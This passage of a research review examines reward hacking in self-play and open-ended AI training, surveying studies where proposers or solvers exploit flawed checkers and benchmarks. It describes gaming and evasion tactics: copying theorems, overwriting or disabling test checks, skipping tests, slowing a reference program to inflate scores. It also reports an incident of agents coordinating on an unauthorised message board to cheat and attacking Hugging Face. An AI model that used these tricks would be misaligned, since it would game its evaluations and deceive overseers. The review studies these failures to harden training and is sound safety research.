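A theory of noisy checkers by Rad and colleagues predicts that a model training on fixed tasks keeps learning as long as the checker does better than chance. By that standard, a filter that lets through 40 per cent of failed programs should still be good enough. Pu and colleagues infer that self-play amplifies the filter's errors, because bad tasks in the pool change what the proposer writes next. But the theory covers checkers that are sometimes wrong about the ground truth, and these solvers never received any ground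 truth. A run with the same filter and a proposer that had stopped learning would be a fairer comparison.

The study varies the filter and the reward but keeps competition in every run. All seven proposers earned more when the solver failed, including the three whose solvers learned well. A competitive proposer therefore doesn't always ruin training, but the study doesn't show whether the four collapses would have happened without one. An unfiltered proposer was rewarded for writing programs with unpredictable outputs, because it earned the full reward of 1 when the solver always failed. A proposer without that incentive might have written fewer of them.

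### Proposers that exploit their own reward

A reliable checker protects the solver's reward but not necessarily the proposer's, as Bailey and colleagues found in *Scaling self-play with self-guidance* (2026). According to Pu and colleagues, the proposer learned to produce degenerate tasks that exploited the training objective. To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues' method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, the guide, which scores each task for relevance. The proposer's reward is the guide's score multiplied by the task's difficulty, so a hard but irrelevant task earns little.

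*CompassPlay* (2026) adapts this method and directly compares two proposer rewards. The proposer sees a theorem that the solver has already proved and writes a related one. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, judges the solver's attempts. In one run, the proposer earned reward for difficulty, measured as 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. In another, it earned reward for usefulness. The experimenters estimated usefulness by comparing how training on the new theorem and training on the original would each change the solver's network. The closer the directions of the two changes, the higher the reward.

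The quickest way to match the original theorem is to copy it. With the usefulness reward, 96 per cent of the theorems eligible for reward were near-copies of the originals by iteration 75, many with only the names changed. With the difficulty reward, the share of near-copies fell below 1 per cent by iteration 40. The experimenters suppressed the copying by multiplying the usefulness reward by a measure of novelty, which is zero for an exact copy.

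The proposer rewarded for helping the solver therefore found a loophole that the proposer with the more competitive reward did not use. However, each method was run only once, and copying is only one way to cheat. A proposer rewarded for difficulty has little reason to copy a theorem that the solver can already prove, but it may have reasons to write pointlessly awkward ones. Still, the case shows that a proposer can exploit its reward even when it gains nothing from the solver's failures and no false proof is accepted.

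### Flawed scores for answers

The document-reading model that Yang and colleagues trained has no proof checker, because a correct answer can take many forms. A simple rule accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer word for word. The model also judges each answer eight times and takes a majority vote, and the answer earns reward if either test accepts it. This allows correct answers in unexpected wording to earn reward, but a wrong answer also needs to pass only one test. For example, a response that listed many possible answers might pass the word-for-word rule.

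Yang and colleagues identify several ways in which training can go wrong:

- The questioner may ask something that the model can answer without reading the documents. A filter discards such questions and penalizes the questioner.
- The questioner may supply a wrong reference answer. Success rates on these questions tend to be close to zero or one, where the questioner earns little.
- The judge may learn from its own mistakes, because it earns reward for agreeing with its own majority vote.

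The last problem resembles the false consensus in Pu and colleagues' experiment. Yang and colleagues limit it by training the judge mainly on cases where its majority vote matches the word-for-word rule. Removing this safeguard lowered the average score on six benchmarks from 47.2 to 45.7. Removing the filter for ungrounded questions lowered the score by 1.0 point.

Stopping the questioner from learning lowered benchmark performance much more, by 4.6 points, because its questions stopped getting harder. A questioner that adapted therefore improved the model's skill, though with this reward it was hardly a rival. The benchmarks do not measure how often any of the three roles cheated.

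#### Partial credit in a physics simulator

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide a more detailed audit in *PhysEvolve*. They first tried a simple form of self-play in which a model designed scenes of moving objects, a physics simulator ran them, and the model answered questions about the result. Exact answers are rare in such tasks, so the model earned partial credit for close ones. The table shows the average over 100 rounds of training.

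| What the solver had to predict | Average reward | Exactly right | Rounds with no exact answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later motion | 0.373 | 0% | 100 of 100 |
| Starting conditions | 0.664 | 6.63% | 75 of 100 |
| A physical parameter | 0.787 | 5.44% | 83 of 100 |

The model had learned to make safe guesses, which were often close enough to earn partial credit. It said 746 times that an object had started at rest, and it chose the middle value from a range of options 145 times.

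The flaw also misled the choice of tasks. The system valued a task according to the solver's average score a, using

1 − 2|a − 0.5|,

which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. An average partial score of 0.373 gives a value of about 0.75, so the task looks well worth practising. With exact scoring, a would be zero and so would the task's value.

The loophole was in the scoring, not in the simulator's physics, and a model training alone on a fixed list of scenes could have used it just as well. The system also left out a type of task. Because the simulator ran each scene only once, the system never produced a question in 100 rounds about what would have happened if something in the scene had been different.

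Hu and colleagues replaced partial credit with multiple-choice questions that have one right answer. For questions about a changed scene, they reran the simulation with an object removed. Accuracy on questions about thrown objects in an outside benchmark rose from 46.1 to 54.9 per cent, compared with 45.9 per cent under the simple version.

When the researchers then stopped training the model as the proposer, accuracy on one outside benchmark dropped from 54.5 to 15.0 per cent, largely because the model often failed to give an answer that the test could read. With exact scoring, an adapting proposer therefore seems to have prevented a collapse. But the proposer was rewarded mainly for valid, varied scenes, and each version was run only once, so this is weak evidence about rivalry.

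### Removing only the competition

Kim (2026), in *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?*, varied whether the model competed against an adversary, which these studies held fixed. A student model drafted a legal argument, and an adversary attacked it. The student earned a "survival" reward if its argument withstood the attack, along with rewards for correct citations, coverage of the required legal elements and proper format. The adversary was a frozen copy of the student, which Kim periodically replaced with a newer copy. A program verified both sides' citations so that neither could win by inventing a case. The control model had no adversary or survival reward but was otherwise the same.

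Kim compared the two models in four ways:

- On the main measure of legal reasoning, the difference was small and not statistically significant.
- In two pairs of runs with different random seeds, the competitive model scored higher by 0.0042 and 0.0068, and neither difference was significant.
- On 18 cases, the competitive model's arguments seemed to hold up about 29 per cent better under attack. With 29 cases the advantage disappeared, and the two models tied on 28 of them.
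- A judge that did not know which model had written which argument preferred the competitive model 28 times and the control 29 times, with 9 ties.

Kim suspected that the adversary had been too weak and ran another trial, updating the adversary every round to match the latest student. In that trial, the judge preferred each model 32 times, with 2 ties.

The samples are small. Winning 28 out of 57 is compatible with a true win rate from about 36 to 62 per cent, so competition could still have had a moderate effect in either direction.

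Kim also found a more basic problem with the survival reward. It depended on overlap between the cited authorities and those in a model answer, but a capable adversary cites the law that supports the other side. The adversary's rebuttals therefore had almost no effect on the score, which measured only how many of the expected authorities the student had cited. If so, the competitive model was training for nearly the same thing as the control, and the null result may be only weak evidence about competition that works as intended.

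Other experiments had similar results. When Wei and colleagues removed the solver's success rate from the proposer's reward, so that every valid bug earned the same amount, the model's ability to repair software hardly changed. They think a single success rate is too noisy for the proposer to learn from. In *CompassPlay*, a model that learned only from solving scored 55.0 per cent on coding tests and 48.0 per cent on mathematics, compared with 56.9 and 47.7 per cent for models whose proposer also earned a reward for difficulty. Before training, the model scored 46.6 and 40.5 per cent, so most of the improvement came without a competitive proposer reward, though the solver-only figures come from a single run.

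All these comparisons measured skill and none counted the loopholes models found, so they bear on the question only indirectly. Competition might increase exploitation by making models much stronger, but in these comparisons it made them little or no stronger. A competitive reward could still change what a model exploits without changing its test scores.

### Formal checking

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) removed most of the solver's opportunity to cheat. The proposer writes a formal specification, a mathematical statement of which inputs a program must accept and what its output must satisfy. The solver writes the program in Rust, together with a proof, and a tool called Verus checks the proof. The proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas ordinary tests try only a few. Verus is sound, meaning it never accepts a program that violates its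 specification. It may reject some correct programs, so Wilf and colleagues trained the solver only on accepted solutions and did not penalize rejected ones.

A model with 3 billion parameters improved steadily over several rounds. On one set of problems, 65.6 per cent of its first attempts succeeded, compared with 34.5 per cent for a model trained only on the original problems. When Wilf and colleagues stopped checking the attempts and trained the model on all of them, its success rate fell to 31.8 per cent. The rate also fell by more than half on two other sets of problems.

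The drop shows how much the solver's training depends on a checker, but the comparison is between a sound checker and none. A solver can exploit a flawed checker only if it gets more reward for answers that fool the checker. Without a checker, every answer counts equally, so the drop reflects training on mistakes rather than cheating.

This system also involves almost no competition, because the proposer earns no reward. It receives example problems with labels such as "easy" or "hard" and an instruction to write another at a given level. The labels had only a modest effect, as the solver succeeded on 55 per cent of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36 per cent at those meant to be hard. The steady improvement therefore doesn't show that formal checking would withstand a proposer with a strong incentive to beat the solver.

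Wilf and colleagues call the training signal "non-exploitable", but it guarantees only that a program meets its specification. If a specification for a sorting program required the output to be in order but did not require it to contain the original items, a program that always returned an empty list would pass with a valid proof, because the loophole is in the specification. A proposer with an incentive to produce easy successes could write many such specifications. This proposer had no such incentive, but the method would still need a way to recognize them if it did write them.

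### Competition or the checker

A flawed checker is a better-supported cause of the solver's exploits than competition is. In Python, turning on the filter raised accuracy from almost zero to about 0.7, while the proposer remained just as competitive. Partial credit let a model earn high rewards for wrong answers. Models with no proposer or opponent have also exploited weak graders in much the same way.

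Competition is a more plausible cause of exploits by the proposer. A proposer that earns reward when the solver fails has an incentive to write rigged or meaningless tasks, and OpenAI had to reward its attacking model, GPT-Red, only for attempts that stayed within the rules. But the copied theorems show that a proposer with a helpful goal can cheat too. In both cases, the exploit works only if the system accepts the task and rewards the proposer for it.

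In the missing experiment, researchers would train four groups of models, combining a sound or flawed checker with a proposer that does or does not get more reward when the solver fails, and count exploits by each role separately. They would need to keep task difficulty similar across the groups, since a competitive proposer tends to write harder tasks. If the flawed checker led to as many exploits without the competitive reward as with it, competition would not have increased exploitation. If exploits were common only when both were present, competition would have led the models to exploit flaws in the checker that they otherwise rarely used.

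## What follows for open-ended training of more capable agents

Open-ended training aims to keep agents learning indefinitely by producing new tasks or opponents, with no final goal. For example, a proposer that never ran out of tasks could keep a solver in training indefinitely. Baker and colleagues presented hide-and-seek as a step towards open-ended training, and hoped that competition in rich physical environments could eventually teach agents "an unbounded number of human-relevant skills".

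### The case for training without an end

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after studying the first t items. The system is novel if, for any T after t, some later item T′ is harder to predict, so that ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). It is learnable if studying more items always makes item T easier to predict, so that ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. A screen of random static stops being novel once the observer has learned that it is random, because there is nothing more to learn.

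By this definition AlphaGo was open-ended, though only within Go. AdA, an agent that practised on a set of 25 billion possible tasks in a 3D world, was open-ended for about a month before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues attribute this levelling off to the limited range of tasks and the size of the agent's network. They argue that any superhuman AI would have to be open-ended, because discovery depends on trying things and adapting to the results, and a model is unlikely to learn to do this from data collected in advance.

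The definition of open-endedness doesn't distinguish skills from loopholes. Box surfing, for example, surprised the researchers but made sense in hindsight. A system that kept finding new simulator exploits could also count as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues do list specification gaming among the risks, and say nobody should be trying to build a system with such problems.

Automating the supply of tasks also saves human work. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) note in *Explorer-Zero* that creating the data for AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate apps, took five months of human effort. In their system, a proposer explores the environment, carries out a task it has invented and saves the state it reaches. The solver earns full reward for reaching the same state. Their largest agent completed 59.7 per cent of AppWorld's test tasks without any human-written training tasks, compared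 with 62.7 per cent for training on the human-written ones.

This design closes one loophole, since the proposer has to complete a task before setting it, but it may open another. The proposer earns a bonus for every intermediate step it declares, which rewards padding the list. A filter rejects tasks with repeated steps, but it counts two steps as repeats only if they change the environment identically and their descriptions share most of their words. A task that lists the same change twice in different words would therefore pass.

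### Why indirect incentives worry safety researchers

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish what designers want, what the training rewards, and what the trained agents come to pursue. In ordinary training, the reward is a direct attempt to describe what the designers want, while in open-ended training the designers rely more on the hope that the reward will lead to it indirectly. For example, OpenAI's researchers wanted agents to develop skills such as tool use, but they rewarded only hiding and seeking and relied on competition to produce those skills.

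Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer of an open-ended system to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products. They also recall the cane toads released in Australia, which did great ecological damage without helping with the problem they were meant to solve. The wall around the hide-and-seek arena is a milder example of unintended consequences, because hiders could push ramps through it.

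Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) add in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that safety checks go out of date, because a system that passes today may later produce something the check did not cover. Hide-and-seek supports this, since an inspection at 200 million episodes would have found no box surfing. They also claim that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety must reduce the third, which is harder to accept as a general law. The definition of novelty implies that an observer who stops learning will be surprised, but not that the surprises will be harmful. And if the system is learnable, an observer who keeps studying it will predict it better. Constant checking would slow the system down, but wouldn't necessarily make it less inventive.

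Learning to exploit loopholes in a simulator may affect how an agent behaves after training ends. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* cites recent work suggesting that models which learn to exploit loopholes in one setting may also do so in others, and that this behavior tends to occur alongside deception.

### Agents that can read their own test

Seekers needed 380 million episodes to start surfing because they could discover it only by accident. A language model can read the code that grades it, or guess how that code works. Dharna and colleagues warn that pretrained models can "supercharge existing failure modes", and recent tests suggest that they can find flaws quickly.

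In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass the automatic checks on 1,968 computer-terminal tasks without doing the tasks. The models could not see the checks' code, but they still cheated successfully on 323 tasks, or 16 per cent. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), a group that includes many of the same researchers, later put the figure at 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22 per cent, in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*.

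Access to the checker's code also makes loopholes easier to find. One task asked for a fast program for a graphics chip, and the score was a reference program's running time divided by the new program's. A model that could read the checker found that slowing down the reference also raised the score, and it reached a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. In 49 attempts without the code, no model found this trick.

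These models had no rival, and their instructions gave them the motive to cheat. If a model can find a loophole in a few attempts, competition does little to help it find one, but could still affect whether the model uses it. A rival that blocks the intended route makes cheating more worthwhile, much as an impossible task does. For a capable model, having a rival may therefore matter less than whether it can still earn reward without cheating.

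Ordinary reinforcement learning can also give models an incentive to exploit loopholes. In early experiments for *Maco-RL* (2026), a project that trains models on software and other tasks, models with no opponent looked up the correct fix in a program's version history or copied the missing code from a spare copy on the same machine.

An incident in July 2026 shows loophole-seeking without an arms race between the agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, learned about OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their most common reason was to learn how the scoring worked so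 that they could trick it. The agent that started the message board had decided its task had no legitimate solution. The agents were cooperating, but earlier competitive training could have shaped them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants experiments that remove parts of the training data, which could test explanations of this kind.

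### Worlds generated by a learned model

Open-ended training needs a huge supply of environments, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that learned world models could provide it. These models learn from examples to predict what happens next, instead of calculating it from written rules. Their mistakes are likely to be worst where examples were scarce, as in the imitation of Doom in which an agent could make fireballs vanish.

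*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this problem mathematically. Let J(π) be the average reward of policy π in the real environment and K(π) its average reward in the learned one. The learned environment is exploitable if it reverses the order of any two policies, so that J(π) > J(π′) but K(π) < K(π′). Suppose that entering by the door wins 60 per cent of games in both environments, while running at the wall wins 5 per cent in the real one and 70 per cent in the learned one, which sometimes omits the wall. Training in the learned environment would teach the agent to run at the wall.

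The paper proves that if an agent may use any policy, including policies that change from one time step to the next, every learned world is exploitable unless all policies rank in it exactly as they do in reality or all score the same. It extends the result to other large sets of policies. Flawed rewards have a similar problem, but if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies, mild conditions guarantee that some imperfect reward never reverses their order, and there is no such guarantee for flawed worlds.

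The proof shows that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the difference will matter. One partial remedy in the paper is to tolerate small reversals and limit how far ahead the agent plans. In an invented example where the learned world makes an error in 1 per cent of steps, about 90 per cent of ten-step sequences would be free of errors, compared with only 9 per cent of sequences as long as a hide-and-seek episode (240 steps). However, an agent that can plan only ten steps ahead may never learn that building a fort is useful.

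The generator can also exploit the reward it is trained on. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) describes video-generating world models that were trained by reinforcement learning and earned high scores for videos in which the task had gone wrong. *RENEW* (2026) proposes using preferences to repair learned worlds that agents have exploited.

Competition could make a world model's blind spots more important. Each new counterstrategy may lead to situations less like the examples the model learned from, and its predictions are less reliable there. In a hand-built simulator, by contrast, the movement rule is equally flawed throughout the arena. If competition leads agents to loopholes, the effect should therefore be stronger in generated worlds. Researchers could test this by training some agents against learning opponents and others against frozen ones in the same generated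 world, then replaying the winning strategies in the real environment to see how many still work.

### Hiring an attacker before training starts

Designers can also use competition to find flaws before the main training begins. Zhong and colleagues built a loop of three language models for this. The hacker tries to pass a task's check without doing the task, the fixer changes the check to block the trick, and the solver makes sure honest work still passes. The hacker then attacks the revised check.

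On KernelBench, a set of programming tasks for graphics chips, the loop cut the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks from 76 per cent to zero, although a weaker model had played both hacker and fixer. On Terminal Bench, a more varied set of tasks, the rate fell only from 39 to 17 per cent. The KernelBench tasks all share one checker, so one good repair protects them all. Most open-ended training would probably look more like Terminal Bench, because new tasks would come with new checks.

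Zeng and colleagues improved the loop by moving the checker to a separate sandbox, where the agent being tested cannot alter it, and by testing each repair more thoroughly. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results, as percentages of attempts, on 102 Terminal Bench tasks that a weaker model had repaired.

| State of the checks | Honest attempts that pass | Successful attacks without the code | Successful attacks with the code |
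| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| After 2 rounds | 92.8 | 18.3 | 76.8 |
| After 5 rounds | 91.8 | 13.1 | 72.9 |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |
| Full loop without testing the repairs | 71.2 | 7.5 | 57.5 |
| One repair, tested | 93.8 | 24.5 | 83.3 |
| One repair, untested | 83.0 | 18.6 | 72.5 |

The loop helps a lot against attackers that can't see the code and much less against those that can. Most of the benefit comes early. The first two rounds cut the last column by 19 points, and the next 13 cut it by only 14. Even without the code, Opus 5 could cheat at least once in three attempts on 18 of the 102 tasks (17.6 per cent). A model training on all 102 could learn to cheat on those 18.

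In the single repair, the fixer had up to 15 successful attacks to learn from, but the hacker had made them all against the same version of the checks. In the full loop, each repair gave the hacker a new problem. On one task, the hacker first disabled a function that the tests used to compare answers. The fixer wrote a replacement, and the hacker found a way to overwrite that too. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests, or ended the program early. Opus 5 then defeated the version with a single repair in all three attempts, and the version from the full loop in none.

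This fits the argument that closing one route makes the next loophole worth looking for. But the full loop also had many more chances to make repairs, which could explain much of the difference. The result shows that attacking again after every change is useful. It is weaker evidence about how competition affects a learning agent, because neither the hacker nor the fixer was being trained.

Repairs that block cheats can also block honest work. When the fixer's repairs did not have to pass any tests, the honest success rate fell to 71.2 per cent. Zhong and colleagues had a similar problem on KernelBench, where they saved computation by testing repairs only on a reference solution. The fixer blocked a legitimate way of writing the programs, and the test missed the mistake because the reference solution was not written that way. Testing each repair on varied, fresh solutions avoids this but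 takes more computation.

Zeng and colleagues have not yet used the repaired checks in reinforcement learning. The table therefore shows how well a finished model can cheat when told to, which may differ from how often a model in training would learn to cheat unprompted.

### Repairs during training

Most designers have patched loopholes after their agents found them. In *Gaia2* (2026), a test of agents in changing environments, an agent learned during reinforcement learning to confuse the language model judging its work by filling its answers with increasingly complicated code. The designers added a check on the style of the answers, which stopped the cheating in later experiments. The Maco-RL team removed the version histories and spare copies that gave away the answers, and protected the test files from changes.

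A flaw is easy to patch when its cause is this clear, but designers can fix it only after an agent has exploited it and they have noticed. They may then need to retrain the agent to remove the behavior. A penalty can also fail to close the loophole, as in the food protection game, where the hiders eventually trapped the seekers in every version.

Designers can refuse to reward invalid wins instead of changing the environment, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. The agent is still free to explore, but somebody has to decide in advance what counts as invalid. A rule against leaving the arena would have stopped the hiders who ran away. Nobody would have written a rule against surfing before seeing it, and a vaguer rule against unnatural movement might also have ruled out climbing ramps.

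### Watching behaviour and changing the test

Reward alone may not reveal a new exploit, so Baker and colleagues also tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. These figures clearly showed fort building. Surfing produced only a slight increase in box movement during the main phase of the game, and a researcher who didn't know about surfing could easily have dismissed it. They expect good statistics to become difficult and expensive to design as environments grow. More capable agents may also interfere with the records, as some of the OpenAI agents tried to do in July 2026.

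Outside opponents have exposed serious weaknesses in Go programs and simulated wrestlers, but each test requires training a new adversary. They are less useful for finding loopholes in the environment. In hide-and-seek, for example, a seeker that has learned to "surf", riding a box over walls, will beat unfamiliar hiders too. To find such loopholes, a designer has to change the environment and keep the opponents the same.

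Ecoffet and colleagues propose training agents in a rough simulator and then giving them their final test in a more accurate one, which avoids the need to build real robots. A hider that relied on pushing ramps through walls should do much worse in the second simulator if its walls are solid. But a seeker that surfs on boxes would do just as well in both if the designers had copied the movement rule from one to the other. The second simulator would expose a mistake like that only if someone else had written its rules from scratch, which would add considerably to the cost.
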